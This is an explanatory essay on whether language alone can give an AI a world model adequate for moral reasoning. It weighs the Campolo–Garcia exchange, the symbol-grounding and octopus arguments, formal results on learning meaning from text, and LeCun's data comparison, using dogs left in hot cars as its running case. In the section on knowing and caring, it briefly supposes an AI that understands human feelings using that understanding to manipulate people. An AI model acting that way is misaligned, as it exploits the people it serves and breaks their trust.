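# Whether Language Alone Can Give an AI a Model of the World Good Enough for Ethical Reasoning

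## The question and the knowledge that ethical reasoning needs

A language model is a computer program that learns from written text and produces more of it. People ask such programs about medicine, law and their own moral dilemmas. A model that has learned from text alone has never seen a dog, felt heat or opened a car door. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how much such a model can learn about the world, and so about whether it could know enough to reason well about right and wrong.

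### A conjecture and a reply

A short exchange on the web forum LessWrong in 2021 set out the dispute. Michele Campolo (2021), in *From language to ethics by automated reasoning*, conjectured that, given enough knowledge of the world in natural language, "an AI can become aligned just by reasoning". An aligned AI is, roughly, one whose aims are good for the people it affects. Campolo expected reasoning about what is true to extend to what is morally true. In his view, nobody would have to write human values into the system as a formula, and it would not need feelings, empathy or social pressure, although he listed all three among the factors behind human altruism.

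The conjecture assumes that morality depends at least partly on objective features of the world, which a mind unlike ours could also discover. More fundamentally, it assumes that a system that takes in only language can reach a human-level understanding of the world. Campolo acknowledged that whether this is possible is a tough question, and he noted that some researchers think human-level intelligence requires subjective experience. In response, he could point to the steady improvement of language models and the lack of a strong reason to expect it to stop.

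Jon Garcia criticized that weak point in a comment. He wrote that natural language carries little information compared with the senses, and that people use it to copy part of one person's "mental map" onto another's. In his view, people build these maps by interacting directly with their surroundings. Words have meaning only because they connect to elements of such a map, so a reader without a map would have nothing to connect them to. Garcia was not sure that any system could overcome this without a physical or virtual body, but he thought one trained on exponentially more language than a child hears might develop a map as fine-grained as one built from experience.

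Campolo answered that a mental map built from language alone did not seem impossible, because language could serve as the external environment. He conceded that nobody could be certain the resulting understanding would be good enough.

A child builds a map of the world by finding regularities in what reaches the senses. A language model can look for regularities in text, and many of these exist because the world has them. For example, people write that parked cars get hot because parked cars do get hot. Whether the regularities in text are enough to recover the ones in the world is an empirical question, which a definition of "meaning" can't settle. The analogy between the child and the model is weaker on action. A child can push a cup off a table and see what happens, but a fixed library of text contains only the pushes that other people made and wrote down.

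### What a model does with text

During its main phase of training, a language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next token, which may be a piece of a word). The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually follows. Suppose the passage is "the dog had been in the closed car for twenty minutes and was", and the next word is "panting". The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave "panting" a probability of 0.5, and about 3 if it gave it 0.05. The program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty, and repeats this process over a vast quantity of text.

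That formula has no term for dogs or heat. A model can lower the penalty by keeping some internal record of where the dog is, how long it has been there and what heat does to animals, or by learning which words tend to occur together. An observer cannot determine from the penalty alone which of these a model has done, so researchers examine networks from the inside, often with a probe, a small model that learns to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. After this phase, developers train models further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or completed tasks.

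### World models, grounding, bodies and actions

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, start with a person asking a robot, "Pass me the cup, but be careful, it is fragile." To do this, the robot needs to represent where the cup is, how it will behave when gripped, what the speaker wants and what would happen if the cup broke. They call this a world model and give it two parts. The first is a set of states of the environment, including states the system cannot observe directly. The second is a rule for how those states change, by themselves and in response to actions. In symbols, the rule is *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability of the next state *s*′ given the present state *s* and the action *a*. For a parked car with a dog inside, *s* might contain the cabin temperature, the position of the windows and the dog's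 body temperature, and *a* might be lowering a window. A stored sentence about hot cars does not meet this definition unless the system can use it to predict what lowering the window would do.

Grounding is a connection between a symbol or internal state and the thing in the world that it is about. Pezzulo and colleagues use the word more strictly, only for knowledge that comes from lived, open-ended interaction, so a text-only system lacks grounding by their definition. The broader sense leaves open the disputed question of whether a connection that runs through other people's words could count.

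Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses and acts. Interaction means learning from the results of one's own actions, as opposed to learning from records of what others saw and did. People have all four of these at once, which makes them easy to run together, but machines often have one without another:

- A simulator of an imaginary aircraft has a world model. It predicts in detail what each movement of the controls will do, and no such aircraft exists for its states to be about.
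- A thermometer on a dashboard has a simple kind of grounding, since its reading depends on the actual heat of the car. It predicts nothing.
- A factory arm that repeats a fixed sequence has a body and learns nothing from using it.
- A program that writes code, runs it and learns from the error messages has interaction without a body.

Photographs do not supply interaction either. A model that learns from millions of them is still learning passively, in Pezzulo and colleagues' sense, because somebody else selected the data. They point out that current systems and living things build knowledge in opposite orders. Engineers typically train on language first and then add vision and action, whereas a child handles cups long before learning the word "fragile". They think the order might matter, particularly for systems meant to share human values, but they say it is unclear whether mostly passive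 training will run into fundamental limits. Passive and active learners might even arrive at similar representations of some domains, such as space.

### Twenty minutes in a parked car

Even an ordinary ethical question, such as whether it is wrong to leave a dog in a parked car for twenty minutes, takes several different kinds of knowledge to answer properly.

Some of the knowledge that ethical reasoning needs is general causal knowledge, such as how quickly a parked car heats up. In *Heat stress from enclosed vehicles*, McLaren, Null and Quinn (2005) recorded the temperature inside a dark sedan for an hour on each of 16 clear, sunny days, with outside temperatures from 72 to 96°F (22 to 36°C). The cabin warmed by an average of 3.2°F every five minutes and by about 40°F (22°C) over the hour, with 80% of the rise in the first half-hour. The rate did not differ significantly between mild and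 hot days. The American Veterinary Medical Association's guidance, *Pets in vehicles*, reproduces a table by Null that puts the cabin 29°F above the outside air after twenty minutes, which means 99°F (37°C) on a 70°F (21°C) day. The table adds the same rise at every outside temperature, so it is a smoothed estimate, and a particular car may heat up more or less than this.

The effect of that heat on a dog is a further causal question. *Drugs, dogs, and driving* (Carter, Hall and colleagues, 2020) reports that dogs pant above about 35°C (95°F) to shed heat by evaporation. Panting stops working when the air is humid, still or close to body temperature, and a closed car tends towards all of these conditions. Flat-faced breeds such as bulldogs cool themselves so poorly that they can overheat at 21 to 22°C. Together, these figures imply that on a sunny 70°F day the cabin passes 35°C between the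 tenth and the twentieth minute. An ordinary dog would by then be panting to stay cool, and the panting would be growing less effective. A careful adviser would not conclude from this that the dog would die within twenty minutes.

All of this is available in writing, which is a better guide here than the senses. In *Parked cars get dangerously hot, even on cool days, Stanford study finds* (Stanford Medicine, 2005), Quinn says that people do not feel hot on a cool day and so believe that the car will be fine. They had not learned from a lifetime of getting into warm cars how fast the temperature climbs, or that running the air conditioning beforehand delays the climb by only about five minutes. Someone who had read the measurements but never sat in a car would give better advice on this point than many drivers.

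The verdict also needs knowledge of minds. The dog cannot open the door and doesn't know when its owner will return. The owner's state of mind matters too, at least for blame, and cases with children show how much it can vary. Null told Stanford Medicine that a substantial number of caretakers leave children behind on purpose because they mistakenly think conditions are safe. Arizona State University's *Hot cars can hit deadly temperatures in as little as one hour* (2018) reports that more than half of the deaths of children in hot cars involve a parent or caregiver who forgot that the child was there. A dog's owner might likewise think the car is safe, forget the dog or not care what happens to it. Few people would judge these three owners alike, even if their cars got equally hot.

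Ethical reasoning may also need knowledge of what distress is like. A system could know that panting fails in still air, and could list the signs of heatstroke, without knowing how it feels to be unable to cool down. Knowledge of how distress feels overlaps with sensorimotor knowledge, which is knowledge of how things look, sound, feel, smell or taste and of how the body handles them. People disagree about whether a moral verdict requires any of this. If reports and behaviour convey how bad the dog's state is, a text-trained system may have all the knowledge the verdict depends on. But if only a creature that has suffered can grasp how much suffering matters, the system might get every temperature right and still give the dog's distress too little weight.

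Ethical reasoning also needs a source of norms and values. A cabin temperature of 99°F supports a judgment of wrongdoing only with the premises that an animal's suffering matters, that owners owe care to their animals, and that the errand does not justify the risk. The last premise depends on the errand, since carrying an injured child into a hospital may justify a risk that buying a coffee does not. Two people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about these premises.

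Finally, the verdict depends on the particular circumstances in that car park on that afternoon, such as the weather and whether the car was in the shade. Researchers from Arizona State University and the University of California at San Diego moved six silver vehicles between sun and shade on three days with temperatures in the 100s°F. After an hour, the cabins in the sun averaged 116°F (47°C), while those in the shade were close to 100°F (38°C). Shade does not make a car safe on such a day. In the researchers' model, a two-year-old child reached a dangerous body temperature in about an hour in the sun and in just under two hours in the shade. On a 70°F day, the same shade might leave the cabin comfortable, although the researchers did not test mild weather.

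The effect of open windows is a better test of whether a reasoner knows the subject or only the slogan. AVMA guidance says that cracking the windows makes no difference. Measurements by McLaren, Null and Quinn support this for a 1.5-inch gap, though they tested it on only two days. The cabin warmed by 3.1°F every five minutes with the gap and 3.4°F without it. *Heat stress in motor vehicles* (1981), a study of cars in the Brisbane summer sun, found that a wider gap of 50 mm still left the interior above 50°C, but opening the windows at least halfway, a gap of 200 mm, brought it close to the outside temperature. A car with its windows open can therefore be lethally hot or barely warmer than the street. The Brisbane cars also heated much faster than the American figures would predict, from 36 to 67°C within fifteen minutes, nearly double the rise that Null's table gives for twenty. General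 knowledge therefore gives a wide range of possible temperatures, which only facts about the particular car can narrow.

Season and place belong on the same list. Carter and colleagues monitored four cars in the English East Midlands over two years. The temperature inside ranged from −7.4 to 54.5°C and exceeded 35°C only between April and September. In a survey they cite, 21% of more than 28,000 dog owners said they had left a dog alone in a car for over twenty minutes, but that figure alone is not enough to tell how many of them did wrong.

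### Advising and acting

Whether knowledge from text is sufficient depends on the task. One such task is advising on a case that someone has described. For example, a dog owner might ask whether they can leave their pug in the car during a twenty-minute errand, adding that it is 70°F and sunny and that the windows are up. The owner has already observed the scene and picked out what matters. The adviser needs general knowledge, values and the sense to ask for missing details. If the owner hadn't mentioned the sun, a good adviser would ask about it, which doesn't require sight.

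Descriptions can mislead, and an adviser that works from words misses whatever the describer overlooked or preferred not to mention. The AVMA guidance opens with the usual excuses, that it was only going to be a few minutes or that the windows were cracked. An owner might describe the case to a machine in the same terms.

The other standard is acting when the AI has to find the facts itself. Imagine a security robot that passes the same car. Nobody has told it that there is a dog on the back seat or that the situation raises a moral question. It has to notice the dog, judge whether the roof will still be in shade in ten minutes, tell ordinary panting from panting that is failing to cool the dog, and decide whether to call someone or break the glass. If it acts, it has to check whether the action helped. Moral competence is the ability to notice what matters morally in a situation, weigh it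 and reach a defensible conclusion for the right reasons. Noticing comes first, and whoever writes up a case has usually done much of it already.

The distinction between the two standards does not quite match the distinction between text and vision. A text-only model connected to a thermometer could read the cabin temperature as a number and so find one of the facts for itself. It would still depend on whoever chose a thermometer as the instrument to install.

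### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Garcia's second objection, which would stand even if the first failed, was that understanding does not supply a motivation to act well. An AI could reach a complete understanding of human emotions and moral systems from text and still not be aligned, because it would need that motivation already in place. It could explain perfectly why the dog should not be in the car and have no tendency to do anything about it, or it could use its grasp of people's feelings to manipulate them.

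Campolo's conjecture concerned a separate component for independent ethical thinking, not language models as they stood. He expected researchers to examine the component's code and test it repeatedly, to learn what it meant by "morality" and whether it was communicating honestly or merely trying to persuade. But he still inferred conduct from knowledge, and philosophers have long disputed that step. Motivational internalism is the view that a sincere moral judgement brings some motivation with it, while externalists hold that a person can judge an act wrong and feel no motivation to avoid it.

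Hot cars offer a small human parallel. McLaren told Stanford Medicine that people who knew the danger would probably not leave their children in the car. This was reasonable to say because parents already care about their children, and the careless ones lack only information. But even people do not always act on what they know. Carter and colleagues describe an annual British campaign, begun in 2015, to warn owners about dogs in hot cars. Calls to the animal charity RSPCA about such dogs still rose from 7,187 in 2016 to almost 8,300 in 2018, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that owners are ignoring the message. The evidence is weak, because a campaign also teaches passers-by to call. With a machine, we cannot assume that it already cares. Pezzulo and colleagues trace human care to bodily systems for feeling and attachment that today's AI does not have.

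Evidence about learning from text therefore bears on only part of Campolo's conjecture. It can show whether words convey enough about the world, and perhaps whether reasoning from them reaches sound moral conclusions. But whether a system acts on those conclusions depends on how its developers train it and what they reward. Garcia concluded that sophisticated language models are necessary for aligning an AI with human morality but nowhere near sufficient.

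### What current models learn from

Garcia had in mind GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on text and released in 2020. He expected it to reshuffle the moral opinions in its training data, including their contradictions. He was judging one early system, and the strongest models have since changed in kind as well as in size.

Few strong new models are now trained only on text, meaning solely to predict or produce written language, with no images, sound, body or environment to act in. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have all accepted images since 2023 or 2024, making them vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text. Chinese developers have followed. *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, a Korean comparison of three recent models published by OhmyNews, reports that all three can process visual input. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max Preview takes images and video. Tencent's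 Hy4 reads detailed images and charts and can operate a computer through its screen. DeepSeek built an image encoder into V4.1-Flash from the first stage of training instead of attaching one to a finished language model. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reports that in November Zhipu added visual understanding to its GLM line on a subscription service for programmers. This suggests that the GLM versions it replaced there read only text. Those earlier versions are probably the closest recent models to a strong text-only one.

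Learning from action has spread as well, mostly inside software. DeepSeek credits the gains of an October update to V4.1-Flash partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and receiving a score. Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* quotes the company as saying that this training relied on "self-feedback" and helped the model build complete projects from scratch. It is unclear from this phrase whether the score came from running the finished programs or from the model's grading of its own work. Only running the programs would be interaction in the full sense, and even then the model would be learning how software behaves rather than how dogs and hot cars do.

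When a current model handles a written dilemma well, that doesn't show that text was enough, because the model may also have learned from pictures and from taking actions. Older and smaller text-only models give a cleaner test of what language alone can teach, but their failures are harder to interpret, since a small model may fail because of its size rather than because it learned only from text.

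## Arguments and proofs about meaning learned from text

Some critics argue that a system that receives only words cannot learn what any of them mean, whatever tests of particular models show. Such a system could print "the dog is overheating" without having any idea of dogs or heat. If the critics are right, Campolo's conjecture fails regardless of what ethical reasoning requires.

### The dictionary and the octopus

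Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese with nothing but a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains unfamiliar characters with other unfamiliar characters, so each lookup only leads to more characters the learner doesn't understand. Harnad thought that a person who already spoke another language might manage it by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, as scholars have done to decipher ancient scripts. Learning Chinese this way as a first language seemed to him impossible. The example illustrates what he called the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them if all it has is more symbols.

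He proposed to solve it by tying a basic vocabulary to the senses. A machine would store copies of the shapes that horses cast on its sensors, learn which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and attach the word "horse" to those features. It could then learn further words by description, such as "zebra" from "a horse with stripes".

Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and he suggested using one to learn the features of horses. Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also read his problem as one for symbolic AI only. Modern language models are neural networks, so a critic who applies Harnad's dictionary argument to them has to show that a network trained on words has the same problem.

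Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, set out to show this ("NLU" is natural language understanding). They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, an intent being whatever the speaker wants to get across or get done. To understand someone is to work back from the expression to the intent. A person who says "Open the window!" has an intent about a real window, which is not a piece of language. Their argument has three premises:

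1. A language model learns only from form, the observable side of language, such as marks on a page.
2. Meaning connects form to something outside language.
3. A learner cannot work out this connection from data that contain only one end of it.

It follows that a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it reads.

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus does not know what coconuts or ropes are, but it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!"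 because B often said that. Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller say that the octopus cannot help, because helping requires matching words to real things, and that its earlier replies seemed meaningful only because A read meaning into them.

Bender and Koller tried A's request on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Language models no longer fail in this way. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen in which language models passed the Turing test, a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. But Cheng and Cotterell think that developers' move away from training on text alone partly supports the sceptics (*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language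 From Textual Corpora*, 2026).

The octopus fails at two different tasks: picking a coconut out of a row of objects and telling A what to do with the sticks. Picking out the coconut takes eyes or hands. Advice, however, consists of words, and the octopus cannot advise A partly because it has overheard only two islanders, who never discussed bears. A large library, by contrast, contains accounts by people who have met bears, sharpened sticks and tied knots.

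Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people constantly think of new things to say and a system without meaning would have to memorize infinitely many responses. This assumes that memorizing is the only alternative to knowing what words refer to. But a system that had learned how sticks, ropes and bears relate to one another could put together an answer it had never read. Whether it can learn those relations depends on what the text contains.

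### Is text only form?

The premise that a model sees only form accurately describes the format of its data, which are files of characters, but less clearly describes the information in them. Bender and Koller say that a model trained on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, with no way of running them and no examples of what they produce, could not work out a program's output. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks in which a programmer writes down what a piece of code should return. Bender and Koller replied that a model could conceivably learn meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them, which would be partial grounding.

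Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, give a reason to think that a model may need no special mechanism to learn something about meaning from text. A programmer who writes `x = 3` and then `assert x == 3` expects the check to pass. Passing checks are therefore more common in code than failing ones, so a model that only tracks which strings are common learns something about what the code does.

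Ordinary prose contains similar traces. Thermometer readings in a hot car determined the numbers that McLaren, Null and Quinn published. The heat itself is absent from the text, as Bender and Koller's third premise requires, but the text still carries information about it.

Yetman (2025), in *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, argues that human text carries enough information about the world to serve as a perceptual signal, and that recent language models are suitably receptive to it. Yetman compares text to the light, pressure waves and chemicals in the air through which people perceive a dog. None of these is a dog, but each carries information about it to a creature with the right receptors. Yetman concludes that symbols can be grounded without images or sound, but not that the models perceive anything.

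The comparison works less well for the facts of a particular case, since anyone who looks at the back seat of a car can see a dog there, but a reader learns about the dog only if a writer mentions it.

Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn language. Dutch-speaking children who watched German television did not pick up German. Infants in an English-speaking environment learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from short sessions with a live speaker, but not from television or radio. Toddlers learn a new word when they and the speaker are paying attention to the same thing, but not when the speaker is behind a screen. These findings are good evidence about children, but much weaker evidence about a different kind of learner that has read vastly more language than any child hears.

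Bender and Koller also limited their argument to models trained only to predict strings. Cheng and Cotterell think that later training on people's preferences adds a signal about successful communication that raw text does not contain.

### Words, communities and senses

Another reply is that meaning need not depend on anything outside language. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the debate, gives justice, prime numbers and quarks as examples. Nobody perceives these directly, and text is well suited to teaching how they relate to other things. The example of justice offers some hope that a machine could learn ethics by reading.

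But the relations between words leave out part of their meaning, such as which side "left" refers to. Suppose someone swapped "left" and "right" in every text ever written, wherever the words name a side. According to the texts, hearts would be on the right, most people would write with their left hands, and British drivers would keep to the right. Apart from a few puns and etymologies, the texts would be as consistent as before, and a reader who had only the texts could not detect the change. An adviser can do without knowing which side is which, because the people who read the advice know, but a robot that has to break the left rear window cannot. A single demonstration would teach it.

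Mandelkern and Linzen accept that words refer to things but deny that every speaker needs contact with those things. As *Agentic Large Language Models* summarizes their argument, we can refer to the Andromeda galaxy because we belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. A model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) notes that Mandelkern and Linzen draw on semantic externalism, which has dominated the philosophy of language since the 1980s. Externalists hold that a word's meaning depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and community.

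However, this kind of reference requires little knowledge. Someone who has only overheard the name "Andromeda" can use it to refer to the galaxy while believing it is a star. Similarly, a model might use "dog" to refer to dogs and still know too little about them to advise an owner.

Researchers have not agreed on an answer. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers by Michael and colleagues, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Pavlick argued in 2023 that the way to make progress is to examine whether models' internal representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

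Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, considers a more general argument: language models lack senses, genuine thought requires senses, and so language models lack genuine thought. He argues against the second premise by describing a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna similarly imagined a man created floating in the air, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs, who would still be aware that he existed. Chalmers's own example is an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and proving that there are infinitely many primes. Such a system seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

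Chalmers then considers two such reasons. Every concept might contain some sensory experience, or every thought might depend on the thinker's surroundings, body or actions. He finds each claim plausible for some thoughts but much less plausible for all. The concept of red can have a sensory component, but there is little reason to think the concept of two must have one. Even Lawrence Barsalou, who has argued that human concepts rest on the senses, allows that AI systems might have concepts of another kind. Chalmers knows of no human born without any senses, and he thinks such a person would very probably never come to think. But that would be a fact about human biology and would not show that other thinkers need senses.

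Chalmers argues that language models' lack of senses doesn't rule out their thinking, though he does not claim that they do think. In *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), his slides for a debate at New York University, he said that they don't need sensory grounding for thought in general or for good enough performance on cognitive tasks, but that they do need it for some sorts of understanding, such as fully understanding redness or how to ride a bicycle.

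A thinker that can only do arithmetic is far from able to give moral advice. It can prove that there are infinitely many primes without investigating the world, but it has to learn from somewhere that a parked car can be dangerous. Knowing what distress feels like may also require experience, as knowing what red looks like does.

Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence requires grounding but not a physical body. They call a system intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. Prediction does not need grounding, since language models predict text well from statistics. Motivation and learning from experience do need it, because something outside the symbols has to make some states better than others. They also hold that a system has to act and observe the results to understand causes. None of the four, they argue, needs a body. They describe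 a program that browses the web, writes and runs code, and has a human helper who follows its instructions. They think it could try to earn money by finding out which kinds of work sell best.

Ma and Narayanan defend AI without bodies, not text-only training. They take no side on whether text alone can ground meaning, and on their account a model that only reads would lack the interaction needed for causal understanding. Experiments on learning by observation can test that claim. Their conclusion also depends partly on how they define intelligence. They allow that physical intuition might require a body, but answer that intelligence does not require physical intuition. That may be true of a program that makes money online, but one that gives advice about dogs in cars needs to know a good deal about the physical world.

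### What a stream of assertions can teach

Merrill and colleagues (2021) turn the dispute over form into a mathematical question. Their learner can ask an idealized source of information, called an assertion oracle, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The oracle represents the most that unlimited text full of true assertions could provide. The learner must assign every expression an internal code, and it succeeds if a second program, with no access to the oracle, can use the codes to tell whether any two expressions are equal in any given context. Merrill and colleagues call this emulating the language.

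In the easy case, every expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Take a toy language with the digits 0, 1 and 2 and a plus sign, and list its expressions in a fixed order: 0, 1, 2, 0+0, 0+1, 0+2, 1+0, 1+1, 1+2, 2+0, 2+1 and so on. To learn 1+1, the learner goes down the list and asks whether each item equals 1+1. The first match is 2, which is third on the list, so 1+1 gets the code 3. The same procedure gives 2+0 the code 3, so the learner knows they are equal. The first match for 2+1 is 1+2, in ninth place, so it gets the code 9, even though the language has no numeral for three.

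The search always ends because every expression is itself somewhere on the list. The learner then knows exactly which expressions are equal, but hasn't learned that any of them are about quantities.

Most languages are harder than this, because words like "it" and variables like *x* change their value with the context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of simple programs that no learner can master. Each program checks whether a number *n*, written out in the program, is smaller than a secret number *M*, and prints the answer. *M* is the same in every program and may be infinite. Suppose the learner tests *n* = 1, 10 and 1000, and the check is true each time. Then *M* might be infinite, or it might be 1001, in which case the check is false from *n* = 1001 onwards. However many numbers the learner tests before it stops, *M* could be infinite or a finite number larger than all of them,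 so the learner must get some program wrong in one of the two cases. An English version begins "There is a number" and continues "*n* is less than it".

Merrill and colleagues conclude that models without grounding appear to be fundamentally limited. But a learner who could act would face the same difficulty. Someone who ran the programs on a real computer, without being able to look up *M*, would see "True" for 1, 10 and 1000 and learn no more about *M* than someone who only read the text. Only a learner who could see *M* itself would do better. The theorem is therefore mainly about how little a learner can determine from any finite set of observations, whether from text or from experiment.

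The standard of success is also strict, since the learner must make no mistakes over infinitely many programs. But if *n* is at most 1000, a learner can find out all it needs about *M* with about ten questions, by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, but they expect a similar result there because the reference of a word like "that" can depend on a situation outside the text.

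### Learning what follows from what

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) reached a more hopeful result by making assumptions about why people speak. It examined whether a model could learn entailment from text. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is.

In the simplest version, a speaker chooses at random at each step from the sentences they believe and the option of stopping. For example, a language might have only two sentences, "There is at least one dog in the car" (*one*) and "There are at least two dogs in the car" (*two*), and 108 texts might include 36 each about empty cars, cars with one dog and cars with two. A speaker looking at an empty car has nothing true to say and stops at once. With one dog in the car, the speaker chooses between *one* and stopping, so a quarter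 of those 36 texts begin with *one* said twice. With two dogs, the speaker has three choices at each step, so each ordered pair of sentences begins a ninth of those 36 texts. The average counts are as follows.

| Dogs in the car | *two*, then *two* | *two*, then *one* | *one*, then *two* | *one*, then *one* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Two | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
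| All texts | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |

A model has access only to the totals in the bottom row, because the text doesn't show which car the speaker was looking at. Merrill and colleagues prove that a sentence *x* entails a sentence *y* exactly when *x* followed by *y* is as probable as *x* followed by *x*. *Two* is followed by *one* four times and by itself four times, so *two* entails *one*. *One* is followed by *two* four times but by itself 13 times, so *one* does not entail *two*. A learner that had never seen a dog could reach both of these correct results by counting.

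Real speakers do not choose true sentences at random. In a more realistic version, they weigh how much a sentence would tell the listener against the effort of saying it, as the philosopher Paul Grice thought people do in conversation. Such a speaker has little reason to say *one* after *two*, since the listener already knows it. The test for entailment then becomes

*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*$) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*$)

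where $ marks the end of the text. The left side compares adding *y* after *x* with stopping after *x*, and the right side compares repeating *y* with stopping after *y*. Repeating a sentence gives the listener no new information, so the right side reflects only how much effort *y* takes. If *x* entails *y*, then *y* is equally uninformative after *x*, and the two sides match. Merrill and colleagues prove that they match in no other case.

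Both tests work only because speakers care about truth. If a parrot produced the same sentences at random, every sentence would follow every other equally often, and by both tests every sentence would entail every other. A learner could recover nothing about dogs or cars from the parrot's text, even though it would contain the same words. Human speakers need not always be right, since the simple proof requires only that they say what they believe.

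Learning by counting takes a lot of text, though. For four-word sentences, Merrill and colleagues estimate that the test needs about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. For ten-word sentences, it needs about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. A language model could in principle need less text by estimating the probability of sentences it has never seen, but they doubted that the models of 2022 did this well enough.

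Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then applied a similar test to real language models. It detected entailment well above chance across many datasets and models, though not perfectly, and it worked in the opposite direction from what the theory predicted. They found that the proof had not accounted for how often people state what already follows from what they have just written. Although this redundancy breaks the rule the proof depends on, the models had evidently learned something about which sentences follow from which.

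Entailment concerns what sentences mean in general. Cheng and Cotterell study what a speaker means on a particular occasion, and they prove a limit on how often any system can recover this from the words alone. They divide the uncertainty that remains after someone has read an utterance into two parts:

*H*(*M* | *U*) = *H*(*M* | *U*, *C*) + *I*(*M*; *C* | *U*)

Here *M* is the intended meaning, *U* the utterance and *C* the context. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the meaning that a listener who knew the context would still have, and the second is the uncertainty that only the context can remove.

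Suppose that somebody says "Don't leave him in there", and that "him" is equally likely to be a dog, a baby, a grandfather or a hamster. The uncertainty is then 2 bits. With *k* possible meanings, the probability *p* of recovering the right one can be no higher than

1 − (*H*(*M* | *U*) − *H*₂(*p*)) / log(*k* − 1)

where *H*₂(*p*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an event of probability *p* happens. With four equally likely meanings, the only value of *p* that satisfies this is one in four, which is what guessing achieves. Further training could not improve on it.

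A person who found the same sentence on a scrap of paper would do no better. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as part of the context, and a language model usually receives that as input, so one earlier sentence about a hamster would remove the doubt. The limit matters most where nobody has written the context down, and there it affects the facts of the case, such as who is in the car, more than general knowledge of how animals cope with heat.

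### A hundred terabytes

Yann LeCun, who spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, argues against text-only training from quantities of data. In an interview that IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, quoted in November 2026, he compared the text that a large language model learns from with what a child sees by the age of four. The sums are easy to check:

- A model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, at about 3 bytes each, which makes 60 to 90 terabytes.
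- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. At about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, that makes 115 terabytes.

Both are roughly 100 terabytes. LeCun said that this shows we will never reach human-level AI by training only on text, and that systems have to understand the real world, which is hard. According to IT Home, he thinks text is a narrow and abstract slice of human knowledge, so models trained on it lack a solid intuition for physics, causes and space. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he made a similar case at a conference in Paris in July, granting that language models handle sequences of symbols well but denying that they would lead to real intelligence. LeCun also has a stake in the answer, since his company, AMI, reportedly raised $1 billion to build world models as an alternative.

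The two byte totals alone cannot support LeCun's conclusion. If bytes measured knowledge, a model trained on all that text would know about as much as a four-year-old, but it can explain heatstroke and contract law, which a four-year-old cannot. LeCun also has to assume that the child's bytes contain something that is missing from the text and necessary for human-level intelligence.

Much of what reaches the eye is redundant. By LeCun's figures, a child who looks at a parked car for a minute receives 120 megabytes, most of them nearly the same as a moment before. A twelve-token sentence saying that the car is dangerously hot takes up 36 bytes, about as much as the optic nerve carries in 18 millionths of a second. Redundancy can still help a learner, since a child can learn that objects persist and fall when dropped by watching scenes that change slowly and predictably. Text is redundant too,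 as thousands of pages repeat the same facts. But total bytes don't measure how much a child or a language model could learn.

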